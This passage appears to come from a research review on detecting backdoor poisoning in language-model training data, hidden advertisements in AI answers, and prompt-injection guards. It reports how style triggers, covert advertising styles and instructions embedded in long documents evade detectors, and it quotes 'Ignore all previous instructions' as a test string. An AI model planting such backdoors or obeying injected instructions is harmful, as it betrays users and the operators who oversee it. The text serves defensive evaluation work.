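The researchers also scored the samples automatically. Perplexity fell for all ten attacks, which would suggest that poisoning made the reviews more natural. Even inserting "I watch this 3D movie" at a random position lowered it by 123 on average. The originals are short fragments with an average perplexity above 300, so adding a few predictable words can lower it. Biblical prose lowered perplexity by 271 and the slang attribute by only 143, although the students missed the slang far more often.

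Two other scores measure how similar a poisoned text is to its original. USE turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the lists, while ParaScore rates the quality of a paraphrase. The fixed sentence, which the students caught most often, scored highest on both. The set syntax scored 0.91 on ParaScore, slightly higher than four of the five AttrBkd versions, but the students gave it 2.1 out of 5 for preserving meaning. Averaged over the five pairs, AttrBkd did slightly worse than the existing attacks on both scores but better on every human measure.

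These scores compare a poisoned text with its original. Inserting five words leaves the rest of a review intact, so the two are very similar. But a person or detector inspecting a dataset doesn't have the original and can only compare the text with other texts.

MAUVE compares two whole collections of text, which is closer to what a trained detector does. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean the collections are more alike. The versions of AttrBkd written by Llama 3 scored between 0.005 and 0.11 on SST-2. These low values could mean that Llama 3's reviews differ plainly from clean ones as a group, even where a single review looks ordinary. The researchers dismissed the values as too small to mean anything, but MAUVE reached 0.56 when GPT-3.5 wrote the biblical attribute and 0.62 for a fixed sentence in news items, so the low values may be informative. Plain paraphrase scored only 0.11,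 so much of the difference from clean reviews may come from machine authorship rather than the trigger.

### Errors the trigger did not cause

Measuring the trade-off between visibility and success requires reliable ASRs, and the students' labels give reason to doubt some of the older ones. A majority of students agreed with the label of 93% of the clean reviews but only 18% of those with the set syntax, supposedly a clean-label attack, because the rewriting had garbled or lost the content. The researchers conclude that mislabelled poison, as well as the trigger, contributed to the ASRs of the set syntax and the fixed sentence. For every version of AttrBkd, at least 93% of the labels were right.

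Test texts can also be misleading. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then tested both on the same texts containing the trigger. The clean model has no backdoor, so the trigger can't explain its errors. They proposed subtracting the clean model's error rate from the poisoned model's to get the attack success rate difference (ASRD). The table gives some of their results for BERT, with the differences in percentage points.

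| Trigger | Texts | Clean model | Poisoned model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | SST-2 | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Syntax | SST-2 | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Syntax | AG News | 6.0% | 94.1% | 88.1 |
| Biblical style | SST-2 | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Biblical style | AG News | 83.3% | 97.6% | 14.4 |
| Biblical style | Hate speech | 89.6% | 90.7% | 1.1 |

Shen and colleagues found similar figures for poetry, song lyrics and Shakespearean English, and gave two reasons. Some rewritten texts are so unlike the training data that a model is likely to misclassify them. By one test, this was true of 21% of the reviews rewritten as poetry. In other cases, the rewriting changed the meaning. If a negative review becomes positive, a model that labels it positive is correct, but the ASR counts this as a successful attack.

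Because the ASRD subtracts the clean model's rate, it can't exceed 20 points when a clean model already gives the attacker's answer 80% of the time, however well the trigger works. The biblical style gained 14.7 of those 20 points on SST-2. The test left little room to measure the trigger's strength, so the score doesn't show that the trigger is weak. Shen and colleagues' conclusion that syntax makes a much stronger backdoor than style depends partly on this limit.

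Biblical style does not always mislead a clean model as often as the 80% in the table. In 2023 experiments, You and colleagues tested the same older style attack on SST-2, with correct labels and poison equal to 1% of the clean data, and measured an ASR of 19.1%. Poisoning should not make a model more resistant to the trigger, so the style alone can hardly have misled this model more than about 19% of the time. The two teams attacked different models and produced their own rewrites, which may explain the gap. For the syntax attack, You and colleagues measured an ASR of 26.6%, almost the same as the 25.5% that Shen and colleagues measured on a clean model, so the small amount of poison may have had no effect.

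The study of AttrBkd does not report how often a clean model errs on its test texts. The low ASR of plain paraphrase suggests that rewriting by a language model causes few errors by itself, but it doesn't rule out errors caused by slang or old-fashioned wording.

Some later work avoids the problem by changing what counts as a successful attack. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, built backdoors that add a particular web link to a chatbot's answer, which a clean model would not normally do. On customer-support messages, models fine-tuned to respond to biblical style added the link when answering at least 97% of triggered messages and at most 2.5% of ordinary ones. For news classification, however, they still used the ordinary ASR. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained chatbots to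 answer a trigger with a fixed hostile phrase. Chatbots trained with the older style-based attack produced the phrase on 76% of triggered inputs and 18% of ordinary ones.

### Whether a trained detector would find it

The researchers tested AttrBkd against seven existing defences, none of which was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the attack's poisoned text. Besides ONION, they tried BKI, which looks for influential keywords, and CUBE, which groups the training texts by the model's internal representation of them and discards the outliers. The other four examine texts sent to the finished model, for instance by altering them and checking whether the model's answer changes.

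CUBE was among the most effective defences, but its results depended heavily on the attack. It cut the ASR of the complete tweet style from 96% to zero but left that of the slang attribute at 39%. It barely affected the fixed sentence, whose ASR stayed at 95%, while the ASR of the attribute that replaced that sentence fell to 26%. With a biblical attribute as the trigger, the ASR after CUBE was 44% on film reviews, 10% on news and 51% on blog posts; after ONION, it was above 99% on all three. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), CUBE flagged none of the samples poisoned with an emotional style.

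The readers and programs described so far had to find the poison without studying labelled examples of it in bulk. The attack's success suggests that a defender who had such examples might do well. The attribute derived from the set syntax, short and choppy sentences, had an ASR of 99.8%, and models poisoned with AttrBkd classified about 94% of ordinary reviews correctly. If such a model were used to detect the style in negative reviews, like the attacked model in the previous section, its balanced accuracy would be about 97%, assuming its ordinary mistakes are evenly spread. The students' balanced accuracy on the same attribute was at most 68%. The comparison is loose because the students judged different samples, and because the model can detect the style only in negative reviews, while the training poison consists of positive ones. But both kinds of review carry the same attribute, so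 a classifier could probably learn to find it in either.

Kaneko gives a formal version of this argument for poison with wrong labels. An attacker who plants a backdoor through labelled examples has, in effect, trained a model to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and use the resulting model as a detector with the same error rates. If no efficient training procedure can learn to recognise the trigger, the attacker can't plant it this way either. Kaneko tested this with a rule too complicated for ordinary training to learn. Both attacker and defender stayed near 50%.

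Kaneko also fine-tuned detectors on labelled examples of three older attacks, starting from the same four language models that the attacker used. On a test set with equal numbers of triggered and ordinary texts, the detectors were right 80% of the time for style, 84% for syntax and 88% for an attack that plants many ordinary words. The backdoored models distinguished the same triggers from ordinary text with 79%, 86% and 90% accuracy. The style detector was therefore about as accurate as the backdoored models, but far from reliable. If its error rate were the same on clean and poisoned texts, it would flag about 200,000 of a million clean documents while catching 200 of 250 poisoned ones.

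That result may not hold for AttrBkd, whose labels are correct and whose style is subtler. The style backdoor Kaneko tested was also imprecise, since it responded to nearly a fifth of ordinary inputs. An attribute with a more precise effect on the model might be easier to detect, even if people notice it less.

You et al. had already proposed a defence, REACT, that uses knowledge of the attacker's style. It adds a few texts in that style with a different label to the training data and retrains the model, so that the style no longer predicts the attacker's label. REACT works only after someone has identified the attack, and the later study did not test it against AttrBkd.

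A detector trained on AttrBkd poison written by Llama 3 and clean reviews written by people could also succeed just by recognising Llama 3's writing, without learning the poison's chosen attribute. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* warns that text from a language model may stand out in some collections because its sentences are too well formed. Such a detector would still be useful to a defender whose clean texts all come from people, but it would cause false alarms wherever clean texts include machine-written ones. Adding Llama 3's plain paraphrases to the clean examples would make the test fairer, because the same model wrote them but they lack the chosen attribute.

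## Hidden advertisements in styles the classifier was not trained on

Two studies come closer than the tests of AttrBkd to showing how a change of style affects a trained detector, although they deal with advertisements hidden in AI-written answers rather than poisoned training data. In both, researchers fine-tuned classifiers to find the advertisements and then changed the advertisements' style, in one study while keeping nearly everything else constant.

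Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, the task description for a research competition, gives an example of a hidden advertisement. A user asks for a budget-friendly cold brew coffee maker, and a search engine's chatbot lists three. A language model then adds a question about drinking cold brew on the go and two sentences praising a tea company's bottle. Researchers created these advertisements for experiments. Real advertisements in ChatGPT carry a "sponsored" label and appear apart from the answer, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

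### Four advertising styles

In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained seven classifiers on a public collection of answers from four AI search engines, mostly to questions about things people buy. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that the search engine looks up documents before it writes an answer. The training set has 22,416 clean answers and 10,311 to which language models added an advertisement. The instructions to those models covered the advertisement's position and form, such as a follow-up question, but not its advertising style. The original test set has 4,316 clean answers and 1,904 with advertisements.

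Three of the classifiers take two sentences at a time and estimate whether the second would follow the first in an answer without advertising. They are built on the language models MiniLM, MPNet and ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. Two more, built on BERT and ModernBERT, are token classifiers, which process the whole answer and label each token (a word or part of a word) as advertising or not. The last two are light enough to run on a phone. One is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and checks which words a sentence contains. The other is a support-vector machine (SVM), which uses an average of the words' numerical representations. Both ignore word order and the surrounding sentences.

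Heineking and colleagues took two distinctions from marketing research. An overt advertisement seeks attention, for instance with very positive words, while a covert one may just name the product as one option among several. A rational advertisement lists features such as price or battery life, and an emotional one evokes feelings such as joy, nostalgia or fear. In an answer about running shoes, an overt emotional advertisement might promise the joy of finishing a first marathon in a certain brand. A covert rational one might add the brand to a list with a note about the shoe's weight.

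The researchers wrote instructions for each of the four combinations, then revised them to sharpen the differences and remove repeated phrases. For example, the covert rational instructions ruled out openings such as "consider" and "for those". The change of style therefore also removed some stock phrases that a classifier could have learned from the original advertisements.

The researchers gave the four new sets of instructions to the original group of generators, the language models that write the advertisements, and to a newer group that included GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick. This produced eight test sets. The newer group also followed the original instructions to produce a ninth. Every set has advertisements for the same 1,904 products in the same answers, along with the same 4,316 clean answers. The researchers had to replace some models in the original group because the provider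 had withdrawn them.

### Comparing the old and new test sets

Because the clean answers are the same in every test set, a classifier's FPR can't change. Only the number of advertisements it finds can. These are the counts for the MiniLM classifier on the original set and on covert emotional advertisements by the newer generators:

| Test set | Found | Missed | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,785 | 119 | 93.8% |
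| Covert emotional | 1,355 | 549 | 71.2% |

The odds of detection are the number found divided by the number missed. Heineking and colleagues divided the odds on the new set by the odds on the original:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{1355/549}{1785/119} = \frac{2.47}{15.0} \approx 0.165$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the new style made no difference. Here the odds fell to about a sixth of their original value, and the fall is statistically significant because the 95% confidence interval (0.13 to 0.20) excludes 1. The researchers call a classifier robust to a change if the number of advertisements it finds does not differ significantly after correcting for 63 comparisons (seven classifiers on nine sets).

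The odds ratio can make a small change look large when a classifier finds almost every advertisement. The ModernBERT token classifier missed three advertisements in the original set and 22 in the new set where it did worst. Its odds ratio is about 0.135, which is lower than MiniLM's, although its TPR fell by only one percentage point and MiniLM's fell by more than 22 points. The TPR is therefore a better guide to how much a disguise helps an advertiser.

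### Results by style and generator

The table gives each classifier's TPR on the original set and on the five sets from the newer generators. The FPR is calculated from the reported precision.

| Classifier | FPR | Original set | Original instructions | Overt emotional | Overt rational | Covert emotional | Covert rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 1.0% | 93.8% | 87.1% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
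| MPNet, sentence pairs | 0.3% | 92.6% | 89.7% | 94.9% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 1.6% | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 80.8% |
| BERT, tokens | 0.6% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, tokens | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Random forest | 5.3% | 91.4% | 72.1% | 71.1% | 67.4% | 43.1% | 43.0% |
| SVM | 40.4% | 81.2% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 62.7% | 55.2% | 50.8% |

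Covert advertisements were harder to find than overt ones in all 28 matched comparisons, and the difference was significant in 26. Rational appeals were significantly harder to find than emotional ones in 20 of 28. Heineking and colleagues suggest that an emotional appeal needs extra vocabulary, which gives a classifier more to detect.

A new style did not always lower the TPR, because novelty matters less if the style is also more conspicuous. No classifier was trained on the overt emotional style, yet four of the five built on language models found more of these advertisements than of the original ones. All five did so on text from the original group of generators.

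The choice of generator had a smaller effect than the style. With the original instructions, the newer generators lowered MiniLM's TPR by 7 points. The covert rational style lowered it by 23 points with the original generators and by 31 points with the newer ones. Across all the classifiers and styles, the original generators' advertisements were significantly easier to find in 17 of 28 comparisons. The newer generators may follow instructions to be covert more closely, or they may just write differently.

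The random forest, which depends on individual words, lost more than half of its TPR on the covert styles. On covert rational advertisements, its balanced accuracy was 69%, compared with 93% on the original set. The SVM's balanced accuracy was 55%, little better than guessing, because it also flagged 40% of the clean answers.

The ModernBERT token classifier met the researchers' standard of robustness on seven of the nine new sets. It failed only on the two covert styles by the newer generators, where it still found nearly 99% of the advertisements. The sentence-pair classifier built on a closely related version of ModernBERT found 81% of the covert rational advertisements. Heineking and colleagues think the token classifier does better because it has the whole answer as context, so it can connect a positive adjective with a product name elsewhere in the text.

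The classifier might also have detected traces of editing, since only the answers with advertisements had passed through an additional language model. The researchers also tested whether the token classifiers could mark the exact product, advertiser and other advertising text. ModernBERT's F1 score on this task was 80% on the original set and 69% on covert rational advertisements by the newer generators, even though a single wrong token made an item count as missed, so it was usually finding the advertisement itself. But no clean answer contained a neutral sentence added by the same models, so the test can't establish that the classifier would not flag such a sentence.

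### Retraining on harder examples

Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *TeamCMU at Touché*, included neutral product descriptions among their clean examples. For the 2025 edition of the competition, they built a classifier and a program that rewrites answers to include advertisements. Their first classifier was a version of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, fine-tuned on an earlier collection of answers with and without advertisements. It was about 98% accurate on held-out answers from that collection, but it found only 33% to 35% of the more natural advertisements that their own program wrote.

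They first added training examples in which five language models inserted advertisements for products the models chose. With one set of instructions for these models, the TPR on the natural advertisements rose to between 83% and 87%. One of the five was the Qwen model that also wrote the test advertisements, so the test text was not wholly unfamiliar to the classifier.

Kim and colleagues next added hard positives and hard negatives. Hard positives are poisoned samples, in this case advertisements, that resemble clean text. Hard negatives are clean texts that resemble poisoned ones. Kim and colleagues collected real products from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o summarise each page and list the product's selling points. GPT-4o then wrote an indirect advertisement for the product, perhaps as a story about someone's experience with it, and a factual text about the same product that expressed no preference.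 The classifier can't separate the two by the product's name, so it has to learn the difference between promotion and information. Both texts were standalone paragraphs, whereas the advertisements the classifier had to find were inside answers.

The table gives the TPR for each version of the classifier on advertisements that Kim and colleagues had not optimised against it. The ranges cover two settings of the writing program's randomness.

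| Training data | TPR |
|---|---|
| Earlier collection only | 33–35% |
| With added advertisements, one set of instructions | 83–87% |
| With added advertisements, twelve sets of instructions | 68–74% |
| With hard positives and hard negatives as well | 81–85% |
| The same data, using difficulty to guide training | 89–92% |
| The same, with the hard examples repeated for balance | 69–76% |

Most of the improvement came before the hard examples were added. Adding them did not raise the TPR above the 83% to 87% the classifier had already reached. The best version also used curriculum learning, which arranges training around the difficulty of the examples, so we can't credit its score to the hard examples alone. Repeating the hard examples to give them more weight made the classifier worse.

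These scores count only answers that contained advertisements, so they don't measure the main expected benefit of hard negatives, fewer false alarms. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) provides a test that includes clean answers, using the competition's 2,055 answers with advertisements and 4,693 without. The best version found 48% of the advertisements, with an FPR of about 1.2%. A larger DeBERTa classifier from another team, trained only on the earlier collection, found 47% with an FPR of about 0.4%. The retraining, which had worked well on one program's advertisements, gave no visible advantage on these.

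Kim and colleagues were nearly informed defenders when their classifier had to detect text from their own writing program, but not when it had to detect the competition's advertisements. Defenders against malicious instructions have tried a similar remedy, training on rewritten versions of those instructions.

### Unfamiliar style or real overlap

A detector's accuracy can fall for two reasons. Its training data may not have included the new style, even though the texts still differ from clean ones. Training on examples of the new style can then restore its accuracy. Or the new texts may overlap with clean text, which lowers the highest accuracy any detector can reach, and retraining can't change that limit. A fall in the TPR alone doesn't distinguish the two. If even one classifier separates the same texts well, overlap isn't the main cause.

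The clearest evidence that an unfamiliar style lowers accuracy comes from training MiniLM on different data. Kiesel and colleagues trained it on the earlier collection, and it found 48% of the advertisements in the 2025 competition, with an FPR of about 8%. Heineking and colleagues trained it on the 2025 collection, and it found 94% of the advertisements in another part of that collection, with an FPR of 1%. The newer collection used more search engines and more generators, so more than style had changed. But the model was the same, and training it on examples of the new material improved its accuracy. The rise from about a third to 83% or more in Kim and colleagues' tests supports the same conclusion.

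The experiment with four advertising styles also gives little sign of overlap between answers with advertisements and clean ones. The ModernBERT token classifier had a balanced accuracy of over 99% on covert rational advertisements by the newer generators, so the total variation distance between these answers and clean ones must be about 0.98 or more. MiniLM's balanced accuracy on the same texts was 81%. Since the texts contain enough information to tell the two kinds of answers apart, the 18-point gap must come from MiniLM's training or its limitations. Heineking and colleagues did not retrain MiniLM on the new styles, so we don't know how much of the gap retraining would close.

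The classifiers also often missed different advertisements. Of all the pairs, MiniLM and MPNet overlapped most in what they missed. On average, both missed 45% of the advertisements that at least one of them missed, and one of the two caught the rest.

The evidence is less clear when the advertiser can consult the classifier. Kim and colleagues made their program write ten versions of each answer and keep the one that their best classifier scored as least likely to contain an advertisement. The share of advertisements that the classifier found fell from around 90% to between 48% and 50%. Fine-tuning the program on similar choices lowered the share to between 46% and 62%. In the competition, the classifier found 22% of the advertisements that its own team had selected in this way and 66% of other teams' advertisements.

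The organisers' own classifier, a ModernBERT model trained on the 2025 collection, found 86% of the selected advertisements but also raised many false alarms, so the 86% is weaker evidence against much overlap than it seems. *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) reports that each entry consisted of 367 answers to 100 questions. Together with the published precision and TPR, this implies that 267 answers had advertisements and 100 did not, and that the classifier raised about 50 false alarms among the 100. Its balanced accuracy on this team's answers was therefore only about 68%.

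Overlap is a plausible cause, because Kim and colleagues had told their answering program to write in a style that would make advertisements easy to add, so its clean answers may have come to resemble advertising. An attacker who poisons a training set usually can't change the clean text in this way and has to imitate it. However, when Kiesel and colleagues read a sample of the answers, they found that many false alarms involved bold type or headings. A classifier trained on clean answers from Kim and colleagues' program could learn to ignore that formatting. Nobody trained one, so the low accuracy may reflect overlap, unfamiliar formatting or both.

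Overlap is easier to recognise in 20 of the missed advertisements that Kiesel and colleagues read, where the advertised product was almost the same as the subject of the question. For example, a user asked about playing games online with a PlayStation 4, and the answer advertised that console. A clean answer would also name the console and might praise it. If the wording is the same, nobody can tell from the text whether someone paid for it. The published rates imply that Kiesel and colleagues read about 165 missed advertisements, so these 20 were roughly one in eight.

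## Where the added text sits in the document

Unlike stylistic disguise, placement changes the text around the poison rather than the poison's own wording. For instance, an attacker who posts poison as a comment under a web article surrounds it with text they didn't have to write. If a detector gives the whole page a single score, the article affects that score too.

The best tests of placement come from a related problem, prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a language model will process, such as an email or contract, so that the model follows it instead of the user's request. Companies use detectors, often called guards, to score text before it reaches the model. Most guards are small classifiers related to BERT, like many of the detectors in earlier sections.

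Some lessons from these tests should carry over to training data, such as how a classifier reduces a long text to one score, how shortcuts can raise a classifier's score on a badly built test set, and what changes when researchers label tokens instead of documents. The test scores do not carry over. An injected instruction has to make a model act at once, so it usually contains some kind of command for a detector to find, whereas poison works through training and may consist of ordinary statements. A filter for training data also has no user request to compare a text with, but it can count phrases that recur across thousands of documents, which a guard checking a single email can't do.

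### One instruction, alone and inside a document

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released guards: ProtectAI-v2, built on DeBERTa, and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas used them as published, without training them on the test material, so they had none of the advantages an informed defender would have.

The experiment varied the wording of the instructions and where they appeared. Some instructions were harmful, such as a scam, and others sounded harmless, such as a demand to answer in emoji or in another language. The harmless-sounding ones are still attacks, because they override what the user asked for. Each guard scored every instruction twice, once alone and once at the end of an ordinary document, such as an email. A guard that recognised an injection by its role should give the embedded version a higher score, because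 an instruction addressed to the model is normal in a user's message but out of place in someone else's email.

The table gives the average probability of an attack according to each guard.

| Guard | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
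| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Embedding the instructions in a document lowered the score in five of the six comparisons, and the one increase was tiny. ProtectAI-v2's score for harmless-sounding instructions fell the most, by a factor of about seven. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model's scores depended mainly on the wording, and were almost zero for harmless-sounding instructions whether or not they were embedded.

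A poisoned document's low score only matters if clean documents score as high. Biswas set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary standalone prompts, then applied the same threshold to documents. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 31% of the documents with a harmless-sounding instruction and 40% of those with no instruction, for a balanced accuracy of about 45%, slightly worse than guessing. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a balanced accuracy of 58% on harmless-sounding instructions and 82% on harmful ones.

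Embedding an instruction also makes the input longer, and length alone might lower the score. To check, Biswas surrounded the harmless-sounding instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. ProtectAI-v2's scores for the two versions diverged as the surrounding text grew, and at 600 characters they averaged 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in padding. Prompt-Guard-2's scores stayed near zero throughout.

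Biswas concludes that coherent text suppresses the signal and that length does not. The claim about length is well supported for ProtectAI-v2 at these lengths. The claim about coherent text is a little less certain, because the sweep compares the two fillers only with an instruction inside them. Some of the 0.600 could be the guard's reaction to strange-looking padding, since its 40% false positive rate shows that it reacts to unfamiliar text.

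The documents with instructions differed enough from the clean ones to be told apart. Biswas also asked a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether each text contained an injection. A random document with a harmless-sounding instruction scored higher than a random clean one 91% of the time. If the total variation distance between the two groups is TV, this rate can't exceed $1 - (1-\text{TV})^2/2$. The distance must therefore be at least about 0.57, which is enough for a classifier to reach a balanced accuracy of 79%. The guards' failure therefore comes more from their training or design than from overlap between the texts.

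Training a classifier on the wrong kind of text doesn't help, however. Biswas trained one on standalone prompts and then ran it on documents, where it flagged nearly every clean one because it had learned to recognize documents rather than injections. Nobody in this study trained a classifier on matching documents with and without injected instructions, as an informed defender would.

### How surrounding text can hide a signal

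The simplest explanation is truncation. Many classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, and if the software cuts off the rest, the classifier never processes anything placed after that point. Biswas ruled this out for the experiment above, where the longest embedded input had 206 tokens. By the same count, half of the inputs had 19 tokens or fewer, which is very short for an email with an instruction added. If the count is right, we can learn little about long documents from this experiment.

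Another possible explanation is pooling, the step where a document classifier combines information from every token into one score. Suppose the classifier averaged a score for each token. A 20-token instruction whose tokens score 0.9 each would score 0.9 alone, but adding 480 ordinary tokens that score 0.02 each would lower the average to 0.055. Real classifiers weight tokens in more complicated ways, but a short passage can still have little effect on the score. Under simple averaging, however, padding would also lower the score, and in Biswas's sweep padding raised it.

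Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven guards on instructions, both alone and embedded in much longer texts. They work for Ivo AI, which makes software for reviewing contracts. The other side writes these contracts and may want to mislead an automated reviewer. Four of the instructions sounded like commands to a chatbot and five like contract clauses. The researchers put each one into 60 contracts, then split each contract into pieces of 512 tokens (2,048 for two of the guards). They counted a contract as flagged if any piece scored above 0.5, so truncation did not affect the results.

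In the table, "recognised alone" is the number of instructions a guard flagged with no text around them. The percentages are the share of contracts the guard flagged after the researchers inserted those instructions, counting only contracts it had passed before. The last column is its flag rate when the inserted text was harmless.

| Guard | Chatbot style: recognised alone | In contracts | Contract style: recognised alone | In contracts | Harmless insertions |
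|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% | 0 of 5 | – | 0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 4 of 4 | 9% | 3 of 5 | 9% | 9% |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% | 1 of 5 | 5% | 3% |
| Wolf Defender | 3 of 4 | 67% | 0 of 5 | – | 3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0 of 5 | – | 0% |
| Horizon Labs | 4 of 4 | 99% | 2 of 5 | 54% | 38% |

The effect of embedding depends heavily on the guard. ProtectAI v2, which Biswas also tested, detected all four chatbot-style instructions alone, but in contracts it flagged them no more often than harmless insertions. This result rests on only 11 contracts, because the guard had already flagged the other 49. The larger Prompt Guard 2 still detected 90% of the instructions it had detected alone. Placement usually made no difference for the contract-style instructions, because their legal wording kept the guards from detecting most of them even alone.

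Heimann and colleagues call the loss inside contracts "dilution": the guard detects the instruction, but the surrounding text outweighs it. Their comparison doesn't show whether the cause is the amount of that text or its coherence, because contracts are both long and coherent. Biswas tested length and coherence separately, but only in short texts. Surrounding text clearly weakens some detectors' signal, but why this happens in long documents is still unknown.

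Length alone affects what a few guards flag. Heimann and colleagues scored excerpts of different lengths from ordinary contracts. Two guards flagged nearly every excerpt longer than about 24 tokens. An older version of Prompt Guard flagged many short excerpts, but far fewer when excerpt length increased from 64 to 96 tokens.

Splitting a document into pieces limits dilution, but each extra piece adds a chance of a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of clean documents that have 40 pieces. On whole contracts, the guards' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

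A third explanation is that a guard responds to suspicious words rather than to the request itself. Heimann and colleagues tested this with 504 short, standalone sentences, varying the request and its wording separately. Starting a sentence with a stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's average score by 0.90, from 0.04. Yet this guard flagged harmful requests slightly less often than harmless ones in the same wording. The best of the eleven guards flagged harmful requests 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The gap was 98 points for Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model prompted to consider an instruction's target and effect. Opus also scored every contract containing one of the nine instructions higher than the same contract without it, and flagged no clean contracts.

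Biswas found the same dependence on words by accident. Adding a sentence that instructed the detector to declare the text safe made the general language model miss more attacks, because it partly followed the instruction. But ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 each caught over a hundred more attacks, out of about 210, apparently because the sentence contained many words typical of an injection. Similarly, if all the poisoned examples used to train a classifier share some conspicuous words, the classifier may learn those words and miss poison that has the same effect without them.

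None of these tests varied the instruction's position within a document, but *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) did, for a detector called DeFuse. It inserted instructions into 100-word pieces of email at the start, at the end and at three points in between, with 500 documents for each position. With the threshold set so that no clean document was flagged, DeFuse found between 98.6% and 99.2% of the injected documents at every position. So position alone does not necessarily affect detection. But an instruction is a large part of a 100-word text, and a detector might do worse when the instruction is one line in a 20-page document.

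Defences other than detectors also appear weaker in long documents. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions. Attacks on it almost never succeeded on earlier benchmarks with short texts, but one attack succeeded every time on long synthetic research papers. The task also changed, so length may not fully explain the difference.

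All of these explanations assume that the added content is readable text. Sinha and Chavan (2026) confirmed in *Hiding in Plain Floats* that a text classifier detects nothing when the payload is not stored that way.

### Harmless insertions at the same positions

If every poisoned document contains an inserted sentence and no clean document does, a classifier can learn to detect any inserted text, whether or not it is poisoned. It may then flag harmless quotations, captions or pasted notices in real data.

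Models can also learn to use position as a shortcut. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examines language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. When given five harmless questions in one prompt, these models ignored questions more often the later they appeared, apparently because they had learned to treat whatever came last as suspect.

Horizon Labs' guard in the table above shows how much this can distort a result. Its developers trained it specifically on injections in documents, and it flagged 54% of contracts with the contract-style instructions that it recognised. It also flagged 38% of the same contracts after a harmless insertion, so a good part of what it detected was the editing.

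In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) built their detector's training data to remove these shortcuts. The detector, also called CLASP, scans for short strings that make a certain type of language model lose track of what it has already processed. The researchers call this hidden state poisoning, but it happens while the model is running and does not involve poisoned training data.

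Le Mercier and colleagues made three versions of each of 2,483 résumés. They left one unchanged, inserted one or two malicious strings at random positions in another, and inserted harmless strings at the same positions in the third. Each of the 15 malicious strings had a harmless counterpart with the same format and similar length. For example, "Ignore all previous instructions" was paired with "Consider all previous instructions". They kept all three versions of a résumé on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier was never tested on a résumé it had been trained on.

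With this design, the classifier cannot infer the label from the presence of an insertion, its position, its line breaks or an opening such as "System:", so it has to use the difference between the malicious strings and the harmless ones. A defender testing a detector of poisoned training data could likewise add harmless sentences to the clean documents in the same positions as the poison in the poisoned ones. If the same language model wrote both kinds of addition, the detector also could not succeed just by recognising that model's prose.

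The matched design makes the test fair, but the test may still be easy. Le Mercier and colleagues inserted the strings at random character positions without trying to make them fit, so the strings interrupt the résumé.

### Labelling tokens instead of documents

A document label indicates that a text contains something malicious, but not where. The average résumé had 1,268 tokens, and in the malicious versions only about 20 of them belonged to an inserted string. A classifier trained on document labels would learn from malicious examples in which over 98% of the text was ordinary. Le Mercier and colleagues instead labelled each token in CLASP's training data as malicious or not.

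CLASP runs the text through Mamba, a language model that processes tokens in order and keeps a running memory of them. It then passes numbers from Mamba's internal activity, one token at a time, to a separate classifier based on decision trees. Le Mercier and colleagues chose this design so that the classifier could not memorise the 15 strings as sequences, but it makes some mistakes unavoidable. For example, the word "System" can begin a malicious string or a line about computer skills, and the next words often make clear which it is.

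CLASP classifies a document by its most suspicious token, so one confident detection is enough to flag the document even if CLASP misses much of the malicious string. Averaging the token scores instead would make short insertions harder to detect in long documents.

The table gives results for the version of CLASP that uses 200 numbers per token. The false positive rate is calculated from the reported precision, given that a third of the documents were malicious. Half of the clean documents contained harmless insertions.

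| Malicious strings missing from the training data | Token F1 | Document F1 | Document TPR | Document FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| One of the 15 (average) | 90.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.1% |
| Five direct commands | 78.2% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 2.4% |
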